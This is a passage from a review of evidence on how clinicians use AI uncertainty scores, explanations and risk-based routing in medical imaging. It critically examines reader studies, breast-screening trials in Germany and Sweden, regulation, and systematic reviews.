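Telling radiologists simply to trust the AI more could therefore backfire. The researchers prove that, in their model, radiologists who only underweighted the AI would still do better with it than without it. The harm comes from double counting, and in the last row of the table a low weight on the AI limits that harm. The weights are inferred from reported probabilities, and other habits might produce similar weights. Fear of liability, which could lead radiologists to revise only upwards, cannot be the whole explanation, because they revised downwards when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. The weights also describe a typical reader, and individual radiologists varied. About 48% improved with the AI, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of software for blood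 clots in the lung, found that such differences persisted after years of live use.

### When to withhold the number

These results matter for deferral because a hospital must decide what the human reader of a deferred film should see. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the cheapest arrangement for detecting opacities, given a cost of $10 per human reading and a range of costs for a missed finding. For each AI score, the film could go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the score.

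If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should read almost all the films. As the cost rises, radiologists should read more of them, up to 51%, and should read most of those without seeing the AI's score. If radiologists reasoned without error, they should see the score on every film they read. The recommendation to withhold it therefore depends on their errors, and training that corrected those errors would reverse the recommendation.

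Like the simulations of deferral in breast screening, the calculation assumes that radiologists would read the same way under the new arrangement. It also treats one finding at a time, although the AI's uncertainty may be low for the lungs and high for the heart on the same film.

### More trust in the same outlines

Some systems show the uncertainty on the image. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, trained a network to outline tuberculosis lesions on MRI scans of the spine, and used Monte Carlo dropout to colour the areas where its outline was uncertain. Higher uncertainty went with more errors on scans from two other hospitals, where the network misclassified 2.1% of pixels in the third of cases with the lowest uncertainty and 18.4% in the third with the highest.

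Nine physicians then judged 30 cases each, 15 with the uncertainty map and 15 without. With the map, their average trust in the outline rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Duan and colleagues present these results as evidence of clinical value.

But the study deliberately included ten cases with good outlines, ten with middling ones and ten with poor ones. A useful uncertainty map should raise trust in the good outlines and lower it in the poor ones. Trust would rise by 0.6 on average if it rose by 1.2 for the good and middling outlines and fell by 0.6 for the poor ones. The average would be the same if trust rose by 0.3 for the good and middling outlines and by 1.2 for the poor ones, which would be dangerous. The published averages do not show whether either of these happened.

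The physicians' ratings of outline quality rose from 3.4 to 3.7 with the map, although the map does not change the outline. This is concerning because, unless the outlines in that group happened to be better, the physicians rated equally good work more highly. The faster reviews are ambiguous, because a physician may save six seconds by looking straight at the doubtful area or by checking less. The map marked the wrong area in four of the five cases where the network failed badly, but this doesn't show whether the physicians noticed. An experiment in which they corrected the outlines would have tested their judgement.

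Trust rose most among the residents, by 0.9 points, and least among the most senior physicians, by 0.4 points. There were three physicians at each level, so the difference between levels could reflect differences between individuals.

### Asking physicians whether the AI is right

A simpler approach is to have clinicians estimate the AI's reliability themselves. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu's *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024) reports a quasi-experiment in Japan in which 20 physicians read 20 medical histories that patients had entered on a tablet. The software added a list of ten possible diagnoses to each history, and the researchers chose the cases so that half the lists contained the right diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for every case, whether they believed the right diagnosis was on the list.

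Answering the question did not improve physicians' diagnostic accuracy. Those who answered it diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 12.75 percentage points lower to 3.75 higher. The study is small, but its result is hard to reconcile with the gain of 15 percentage points that the researchers designed it to detect.

The answers suggest why:

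| | Physician's answer was right | Physician's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List contained the diagnosis | 87 | 13 |
| List did not contain it | 36 | 64 |

The physicians believed the list in 151 of 200 judgements, and recognised only 36 of the 100 wrong lists. They had no uncertainty estimate, so they could only compare the list with their own idea of the case, and someone who does not know the diagnosis cannot tell that it is missing. Physicians diagnosed more accurately when they judged the list correctly (54.5% against 20.8%), but better judgement of the AI need not have caused this, because knowing the disease helps with both tasks. Sakamoto and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier drone simulation in which the system warned people who relied on it too much, and their performance improved. The physicians were only asked a question and received no such warning.

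### Which feature is the model unsure about?

Clinicians may care more about why a prediction is uncertain than how uncertain it is. Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, interviewed five cardiac critical care clinicians at a children's hospital about a model that continuously predicts the risk of cardiac arrest within ten minutes. All five wanted to know which measurements had changed the risk and the uncertainty. They were used to gaps in the data, such as when a sensor falls off, and would discount a prediction because of them. They would also check on a patient whose predicted risk was rising, however uncertain the prediction was.

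Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, offer a way to trace uncertainty to particular features. They train an extra component, a decoder, to rebuild a patient's data from the network's internal features. It learns from the same patients as the network, so it should rebuild familiar data well and unusual data badly. The total uncertainty is

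$$u = \sum_j \omega_j\,|x_j-\hat x_j|$$

where *x_j* is the patient's value for feature *j*, *x̂_j* is the rebuilt value, and *ω_j* is the feature's share of the prediction according to a relative of integrated gradients. Each term of the sum is one feature's contribution to the uncertainty.

In one example, the model wrongly predicts, with an uncertainty of 0.916, that a 71-year-old man has lung cancer. Smoking accounts for 0.48, sex for 0.24 and alcohol for 0.11. An oncologist concluded that a yes-or-no entry for smoking is not enough and that the model needs to know how much the man smokes. This is a sensible conclusion, but it came from the oncologist rather than the method. The 0.48 means only that the decoder reconstructed an influential value poorly, and the method cannot attribute uncertainty to a measurement that the model was not given.

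On four medical datasets, the score separated wrong predictions from right ones at least as well as the alternatives tested, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.93. Wang and colleagues prove that the prediction error stays within fixed multiples of the uncertainty, but they assume that the network's layers are invertible and have no nonlinear step. Practical deep networks don't meet these assumptions, so the test results are better evidence than the proof.

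Five medical experts then tried the method on nine predictions about blood cells. Three predictions were correct with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts first saw each prediction with its uncertainty score, and agreed with the six wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues take this as proof that scores alone do not prevent overreliance. However, half of those 30 responses were to predictions with low uncertainty, where the score encouraged agreement. The pooled figure therefore does not show whether high uncertainty scores made the experts less likely to agree.

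Next, the experts saw which parts of the cell accounted for the uncertainty. Their confidence tended to rise when the prediction was correct and fall when it was wrong and its uncertainty was high. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. The study had no comparison group, so the changes might partly come from looking at the cell a second time. The experts reported only changes in confidence, not new diagnoses.

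In four responses to the confidently wrong predictions, the expert became more confident, explaining each time that the uncertain parts matched their own doubts. Harrigan and colleagues had concluded that a trustworthy model is one that is uncertain when the clinician is. These four responses show the risk in that standard, since a model can be uncertain about the same parts of a cell as the clinician and still misidentify the cell.

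### Lists of possible answers

A conformal prediction set is a list of possible answers that is longer when the model is less certain. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested these sets in a preregistered randomised trial with lay people. The three tasks, none of them medical, were naming objects photographed from odd angles, labelling the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. Participants had to choose one answer with no help, with the model's top three answers, or with a conformal set of about the same coverage.

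People with conformal lists were more accurate than people with fixed lists on all three tasks. The conformal lists were also shorter, averaging 1.68 objects for the photographs. Many of them must have contained a single object, which showed participants the model's top answer. The fixed lists of three did not show it, because Cresswell and colleagues withheld the order of the answers. The benefit may therefore come as much from seeing the model's top answer as from seeing how uncertain that answer was. A group that saw only the top answer and its probability would have settled this, but the trial had none. Participants also saw the correct answer after every decision, which clinicians rarely do.

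A search of preprints found no controlled trial of conformal sets with clinicians, though medical journals may contain one. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) leaves a trial with radiologists to future work. The lists the Japanese physicians saw can't stand in for conformal sets, because they always had ten entries and contained the right diagnosis for only 45.1% of the 381 patients from whom the researchers drew their cases. A list with 90% coverage and a length that varied with the case might have led to different judgements.

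### Number, category, interval, set or abstention

Each format keeps some of the information in a prediction and drops the rest. For the chest film with a 0.82 probability of pneumonia, the screen might show:

| Format | On the screen | What the clinician cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.82 | How much the prediction varies between networks |
| Category | "Likely" | Whether the probability is 0.71 or 0.89 |
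| Interval | 0.73 to 0.91 | Which other diagnoses are possible |
| Set | Pneumonia or fluid around the lung | Which of the two is more probable |
| Abstention | "Refer to a radiologist" | What the model would have predicted |

Numerical probabilities are the most studied format, and the evidence on them is mixed. Probabilities for seven diagnoses helped the raters in Tschandl's study of skin lesions, but probabilities for chest findings did not help Agarwal's radiologists on average. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and replacing numbers with words may not fix this. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gave participants qualitative recommendations and also found that they gave the AI too little weight. That experiment and Agarwal's had different participants and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show which format works better.

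The only evidence on intervals is the opinions of Harrigan's five clinicians, who saw sketches of a risk curve. All five first preferred a plain band around the curve, because it showed both the value and the error. The band mostly prompted them to talk about the value, whereas a sketch that emphasised the stretches of low uncertainty led all five to discuss how the risk and its uncertainty changed together, although two found it unintuitive. They mistrusted a version that used fading colour, because it reminded them of a faulty monitor.

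*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how prediction sets affect people's decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

Agarwal's comparison for middling scores comes closest to testing abstention. Radiologists did better on those films when they didn't see the AI's score. But nobody told them that the AI was unsure about those films, and telling them might change how they read.

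## Evidence from hospitals and screening programmes

In a reader study, researchers can plant wrong predictions, show the same case with and without the software, and score each answer against a known diagnosis. They have none of this control when the software is in live use. Nobody knows what a doctor would have decided without it, and hospitals usually install a prediction and its explanation together, so their effects are hard to separate. The disease may also be rare. In the German screening study described below, the average radiologist read about 7,800 mammograms in 20 months, and fewer than 50 of those women turned out to have cancer. But researchers need to study live use to learn whether clinicians open the software at all, how they treat it when they are busy, and what happens to the patients afterwards.

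### A pneumonia map in the emergency department

During the first wave of COVID-19, a health system in San Diego added a coloured map to the chest X-rays in its two emergency departments. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45 physicians there saw predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses. The original paper, *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020), supports neither claim.

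The map came from a segmentation network, which outputs a probability of consolidation for every pixel. Its colours therefore showed the prediction itself rather than an attribution explaining it. The developers chose to display the map instead of a single number so that physicians would weigh it against the patient's other clinical information.

Carlile and colleagues also didn't measure diagnoses. The software processed 1,855 X-rays in a month, and research assistants asked physicians three questions about 202 of them. In 41 responses (20%), the physician said the map had contributed to a decision. Twelve of these mentioned the treatment plan, 11 further tests, and only six the final diagnosis. But the assistants didn't ask what the physician would have concluded without the map, and the study had no control group. Several physicians said the map had prompted them to order coronavirus tests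 that came back positive. These anecdotes came from people who could decline the survey, so they can't show whether decisions improved overall. The study mainly shows that physicians usually reported no difference from the map.

Ud Din and colleagues found only three other prospective clinical studies among the 51 in their review. One reported more accurate grading of narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound at three centres. In another, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of fetal ultrasound scans and found the outlines of the anatomy useful in 72.4% of cases.

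### Marking only the extremes in Germany

Breast screening programmes have produced far larger studies. Their software explains little and mainly uses a score to decide how radiologists handle each examination.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. Vara, the company that makes the software, employed some of the researchers. In this study, called PRAIM, two radiologists independently read every examination, as is normal in Germany. If either found an examination suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

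The software gives each examination a score from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). Below a low threshold, it tags the examination "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. Above a high threshold, it shows nothing unless the radiologist judges the examination unsuspicious, in which case a warning marks the suspicious area and prompts a second look. Between the thresholds, it shows neither a tag nor a warning.

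The results look very different before and after statistical adjustment:

| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer, unadjusted | 14.5% | 15.6% |
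| Recalled women who had cancer, adjusted | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, screening with the software found 17.6% more cancers (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) without more recalls. Before adjustment, recalls were 16% higher with the software, so the finding of no increase depends entirely on the adjustment.

### Radiologists who switched software

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together and its annotations did not display well beside those of colleagues who used other software. The examinations read with AI were therefore easier on average, with 59.4% tagged normal against 53.3% of the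 others. A reader study would not have revealed this habit, because its participants use the viewer the researchers give them.

The researchers learned of the problem during the study and replaced their planned analysis. For each examination, they estimated the probability *e* that someone would read it with AI, given the radiologists involved and whether it had the tag. They then weighted the examinations as follows:

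$$w = \begin{cases} 1-e & \text{if read with AI}\\ e & \text{if read without it}\end{cases}$$

Suppose two radiologists use the AI viewer for 90 of 100 tagged examinations. Each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 a weight of 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of 9. The group with more tagged examinations then no longer has an advantage in the comparison.

This corrects only for the differences that go into *e*. Among examinations without the "normal" tag, 3.7% of those read with AI crossed the high threshold, compared with 3.3% of those read without it, so the AI group may have started with somewhat more conspicuous cancers. If the gap arose because different radiologists serve different sites, the weights correct for it, but adjusting for the tag alone would not. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other methods. When they replaced the AI with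 a dummy intervention, the difference in detection was 0.8%, which they take as a sign that no confounding remained. However, the interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so a bias of several points is still possible.

The warnings provide evidence that doesn't depend on comparing the groups. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings after calling an examination unsuspicious, and changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The researchers say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though a second reader might have caught some. Only follow-up over two to three years can show how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were right.

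The "normal" tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 on unmarked ones. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 among the 107,164 in the other group (0.23 per 1,000). With so few cancers, the difference could be due to chance, and different radiologists contributed to the two groups, but the results are also consistent with overreliance on the tag.

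Finding more cancers also does not necessarily help more women. The one additional cancer per 1,000 included about 0.6 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant.

### A randomised trial in Sweden

The MASAI trial avoided self-selection by assigning women at random, and it followed them for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main outcome for 105,915 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, software scored examinations from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and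 two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports that screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000), with 44% less reading work. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. A screening method that finds dangerous cancers earlier should lead to fewer interval cancers.

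Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as they had aimed to do. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the interval extends from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

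Sensitivity, the share of all cancers (including interval cancers) that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. ecancer reports that screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers to find. Apart from chance variation, the 65 extra cancers in the AI group must be ones that would otherwise have surfaced later or never. The European position paper describes the benefit as genuine because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but some small invasive cancers grow slowly, and the next screening rounds will provide better evidence.

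The trial tested scores, routing and detection support together, so it can't show whether any one of them helped. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the trial was limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. It still provides much stronger evidence of usefulness than any trial of heatmaps or prototypes.

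Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, did not show radiologists the AI's results, so the AI could not sway a first reading. This avoided the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found when radiologists saw the AI's probabilities. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, an examination that the AI scored above a threshold went to the consensus conference even if no radiologist had flagged it.

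### Why a risk score is not an uncertainty estimate

All three screening systems rank examinations by suspicion, whereas an uncertainty estimate indicates how likely a prediction is to be wrong. Suppose 1,000 women include six with cancer, and five of the six are among the 100 women with a score of 10. A woman with that score has a 5% chance of cancer, and a woman with a lower score about 0.1%. A rule like MASAI's gives a second reading to the women at highest risk, whether or not the model is unsure about them.

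A calibrated probability could serve both purposes, since at 0.5 either answer is equally likely to be wrong. But a rank from 1 to 10 isn't a probability, and even a calibrated probability may not show that an image is unlike those the model was trained on. A mammogram from a new machine might score 3 and get a single reading, even though disagreement within an ensemble or a large distance from the training images would have been a reason for a second reading.

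PRAIM describes the low and high scores as "confident" predictions, but the developers used older data to set the thresholds so that about 60% of examinations would be tagged as normal and 1.5% would trigger the warning. These percentages are targets for how many examinations to mark, so a clinician can't infer an error rate from them.

Low scores do not rule out cancer either. *Performance across different versions* tested two versions of MASAI's software on past examinations, and about 55% of interval cancers had scored 9 or lower. Some of these cancers may not have been visible yet, so the low scores were not necessarily all errors by the software.

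### When the score changes its meaning

A routing rule works as intended only while a given score keeps the same meaning. Of the cancers found at screening, 87.1% scored 10 with the older version of the software and 93.5% with the newer version. Installing the update could therefore change which women get two readings at a hospital, even if its rule stayed the same. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM.

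Using software at new sites causes similar problems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a live run of Google's mammography software on 9,266 cases at 12 sites of Britain's National Health Service, with no effect on care. The data differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold had to be reset. A silent run like this is worth doing because it can expose such problems before any woman's care depends on the software.

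A site can see within days whether the share of examinations that the software tags as normal has changed. In PRAIM this share was 56.7%, a little below the intended 60%. Missed cancers are much harder to track. Radiologists found 45 cancers among PRAIM's 262,055 tagged examinations, so a site that screens 20,000 women a year would expect about two a year and could not distinguish a doubling from chance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* estimates an average AUROC of about 0.89 across studies, with a plausible range of 0.73 to 0.96 for a new setting. It concludes that each programme needs to validate the software locally.

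These checks cover thresholds and accuracy, but evidence is missing on whether stated probabilities stay calibrated from year to year. Evidence from routine care is also missing for conformal sets, alarms for unfamiliar images and prototypes. None of the four prospective studies in Ud Din's review used a prototype network. A search also found no audit of whether makers of cleared products disclose how they tested the heatmaps or confidence scores those products display. Hospitals may be using such tools without publishing results.

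### What the rules require

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so adding a heatmap does not free an X-ray classifier from oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that makers tell users about a model's performance and limitations and plan how to monitor it after release. It leaves makers to choose whether to display an explanation.

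The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classifies many medical AI systems as high-risk. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems so that users can interpret the output, and to state the systems' accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay alert to overreliance and override the system. These duties can conflict, because a persuasive written explanation may make an output easier to interpret but also make people more likely to follow it when it is wrong, as Xu's lay participants apparently did.

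These duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, argues that the EU AI Act gives patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of AI-driven recommendations. However, the right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only systems on a particular list, which includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general. The EU's data protection law also has safeguards, but only for decisions "based solely on automated processing". A doctor's involvement is meant to protect patients, but Ankolekar points out that it may weaken their claim to an explanation.

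Neither law defines a meaningful explanation. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform worse, and what the alternatives are. A heatmap provides none of this. To give patients this information, a hospital would need calibrated probabilities and results from testing the system on similar patients.

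## What clinicians report and what reviews of the studies find

Clinicians as well as lawmakers want explanations. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians and medical students, about five of them students, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Participants also saw AI diagnoses of chest X-rays, half of which were wrong. On average, half of the participants trusted a wrong diagnosis.

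They rated eight kinds of explanation, and a diagnosis without one, on scales from 1 to 5. The results for five of the nine displays were:

| Shown with the diagnosis | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box around the suspicious area | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
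| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box and written report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Participants rated the heatmap below no explanation on everything except completeness, and they also made wrong diagnoses most often with it. With the box and report, the display they liked best, 32% of their diagnoses were still wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. Each display came with only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis, so a difficult film could account for much of the difference between displays.

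A box and a report show where the disease is and what else is on the film, much as a radiologist would, but they don't show how the network reached its diagnosis. Some clinicians who ask for an explanation may therefore want a fuller answer rather than an account of the computation. Most participants (63%) also said they had no experience with AI-based diagnosis.

Presentation matters for tables of measurements too. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a controlled study of 63 surgeons and physicians who prescribed blood products before operations. Explanations in a clinician-friendly format scored higher than raw SHAP plots on acceptance, trust and usability. All three scores can rise even if the prescriptions don't improve. Greater acceptance helps the patient only when the advice is right, and in Xu's experiment lay people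 followed wrong advice most readily when it came with written reasons.

### Trust and reliance among 223 dermatologists

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured both what dermatologists said about an AI system and what they did with its advice. Each of the 223 participants placed 24 skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, saw the AI's answer without an explanation, and could then revise their own. The AI was right on 19 of the 24 lesions. Participants rated their trust in the AI after using it.

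Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI agreed with it more often, whether or not it was right. For each extra point on the five-point trust scale, they corrected about 5 percentage points more of their own mistakes when the AI was right, and kept about 7 percentage points fewer of their own correct answers when it was wrong.

Küper and colleagues report that trust explained 24.1% of the variance in the first behaviour and 21% in the second. These figures are probably too high. In a regression with one predictor, the share of variance explained follows from the test statistic *F* and the residual degrees of freedom, here 221:

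$$R^2 = \frac{F}{F+221} = \frac{13.9}{13.9+221} \approx 0.06$$

The square root of this is 0.24, so the published 24.1% looks like a correlation that someone mistook for a share of variance. Squaring 0.21 likewise reduces the 21% to about 4%. Barbu and colleagues repeat the 24% figure. Even 24% would leave most of the behaviour unexplained, and if the correct figure is 6%, a dermatologist's stated trust is a very poor guide to how they will use the advice.

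The main problem in this experiment was underreliance. In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 of them (10%). When dermatologists were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points with right advice and fell by 7 with wrong advice, for an average gain of about one point. Their final accuracy was about 65%, although copying the AI would have given 79%. The scoring slightly exaggerates their underreliance, because it counted any answer near the middle of the scale as wrong, even if the dermatologist had moved towards the AI.

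Wagner and Schlippe's participants seem to have trusted the AI far more than Küper's dermatologists did. But few of Wagner and Schlippe's participants were radiologists, while the dermatologists worked in their own specialty and committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Either difference could have affected their trust, so neither study gives a general rate at which doctors follow wrong advice.

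### Fifty-one studies of explanations for medical images

Ud Din and colleagues examined the wider literature in their review of May 2026, which covers 51 studies in which the researchers had health professionals evaluate explanations. They counted how often studies that measured an outcome directly reported a positive effect:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 91% |
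| Understanding | 33 | 76% |
| Trust | 33 | 73% |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 68% |
| Safety | 6 | 33% |

Six of the 51 studies directly tested safety, meaning whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept a wrong prediction. Two found that they do, two found the opposite, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Six studies are too few to estimate how often explanations improve safety, since a 95% interval around two out of six runs from about 4% to 78%. The other 45 studies did not test safety directly, although regulators often give it as the reason for requiring explanations.

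The studies were also small, with a median of ten evaluators. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and eight at low risk. These ratings partly reflect sample size, because any study with fewer than ten clinicians automatically counted as high risk. The ratings add up to 52 studies, not 51, as do the counts of study designs, so the reviewers may have counted one study twice, though this hardly changes the proportions.

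The eight low-risk studies show how much the results depend on what researchers measured:

| Participants | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 118 non-experts | Ratings of three kinds of explanation | Altered images rated above heatmaps |
| 97 clinicians | Ratings of Grad-CAM maps | High understanding and trust |
| 46 clinicians | Ratings of explanations for fetal scans | Mostly useful |
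| 45 emergency physicians | Reported influence of a coloured map | Usually none |
| 35 neurosurgeons | Diagnoses with and without a heatmap | No significant gain from the heatmap |
| 31 geneticists | Ratings of a tool for facial images | High satisfaction |
| 28 clinicians | Diagnoses with increasingly detailed explanations | Accuracy fell |
| 27 ophthalmologists | Self-rated and actual understanding | Self-ratings often too high |

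All four clearly favourable results are ratings. Neither of the two studies that compared diagnoses with and without explanations found a benefit.

### Are examples better than heatmaps?

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based explanations gave the most consistently positive results. They suggest that examples make clinicians compare alternatives, whereas a heatmap lets them look passively at a coloured area. That is plausible, but only 11 of the 51 studies used examples, while 37 used attributions.

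The largest of the 11 studies, with 118 participants, is the one Ud Din and colleagues call the most rigorous in the review. They count its participants among the review's 861 "clinicians", although none were medical experts. The study compared counterfactuals with two kinds of heatmap. A counterfactual is a copy of the patient's image that software has altered just enough to change the model's prediction, for example by removing the signs of pneumonia. It is neither a prototype nor a past case. The study had no group without an explanation, so it can't show that counterfactuals are better than a prediction alone.

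Both studies with a positive safety result come from a group led by Federico Cabitza, and they had 16 and 10 participants. In the first, doctors saw similar cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the second, doctors saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. That result may be due to the opposing arguments, which a system could present without examples.

In the study of six radiologists using Proto-Caps, the radiologists' confidence tended to rise when they saw explanations, even when the model was wrong. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this result among the failures of attribution methods, but the explanations included prototypes, so it is also evidence against examples. Only two of the 51 studies in their review used ProtoPNet or a closely related model, so the review can't establish whether prototypes help clinicians. Its findings justify larger trials of examples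 but are not yet enough for a hospital to prefer them.

The review's evidence for explanations based on clinical concepts has similar limits. For prostate scans, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly in one study and seven rated concept-based explanations well in another, but the studies had different designs.

### Reviews of trust and of cancer imaging

An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), examined only whether explanations change trust. It screened 778 articles and found ten suitable studies. Trust rose in five and didn't change in three. In the other two, it rose or fell depending on the explanation. One of the three studies that found no change had two physicians, and the review elsewhere describes one of the three as inconclusive. One of the five positive studies did not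 clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

None of the ten studies assessed how much trust the AI deserved, so a rise in trust can't be counted as a benefit. In one of the studies, markings on X-rays made internal and emergency medicine physicians more accurate (p = 0.042) but had little effect on how much they trusted the advice.

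Both reviews selected studies that involved clinicians, but most development work stops before that stage. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) covers 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024, and 48% of them reported no check of their explanations. Among the 193 that did, the most common check was to ask experts or users for their opinion, typically on whether the explanation looked reasonable, and an unfaithful map can pass that check. Only ten studies relied on quantitative measures, most of which assessed the predictions rather than the explanations.

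Examples were rarer still, used in only six of the 305 studies that added explanations after training. Only 17.5% of all 371 studies shared their code, so outsiders usually can't run the missing checks. About 12% reported building the model into decision-support software, and few of these systems had reached clinical use.

### Why so many results are favourable

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed studies of people working with AI across healthcare and found positive results in 121 of 140 (86%). These results are hard to reconcile with the experiments in which explanations added little, or with Agarwal's study, in which radiologists did no better on average when given the AI's probabilities.

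Publication bias could account for part of the difference. Suppose 100 teams each test an explanation that has no effect, and by chance accuracy rises slightly for 50 teams and falls slightly for the other 50. If 40 of the teams that saw a rise publish, but only ten of those that saw a fall, 80% of the published studies will be favourable. Small studies make this worse, because their chance results are larger and a team loses less work by abandoning one. Researchers can look for publication bias by comparing effects in small and large studies, but Ud Din and colleagues judged their 51 studies too varied to combine, so the size of any publication bias here is unknown.

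Self-report also biases results in favour of explanations. About 41% of the studies in Ud Din's review had experts inspect or rate explanations without measuring any change in diagnosis. Of the 57 studies in Strong's review that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on self-report. Clinicians who rate a display for the team that built it may want to be encouraging, and even an honest rating can be wrong, as when the ophthalmologists overestimated their own understanding. Ud Din and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

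Missing controls are another cause, but it matters which control is missing. In Strong's review, 54 studies did not compare clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it. The lack of this comparison alone does not seem to produce the favourable results, since results were positive in 76 of the 87 studies that the review counts as making the comparison (87%) and in 45 of the other 53 (85%). The important control for studying explanations is the same AI without them.

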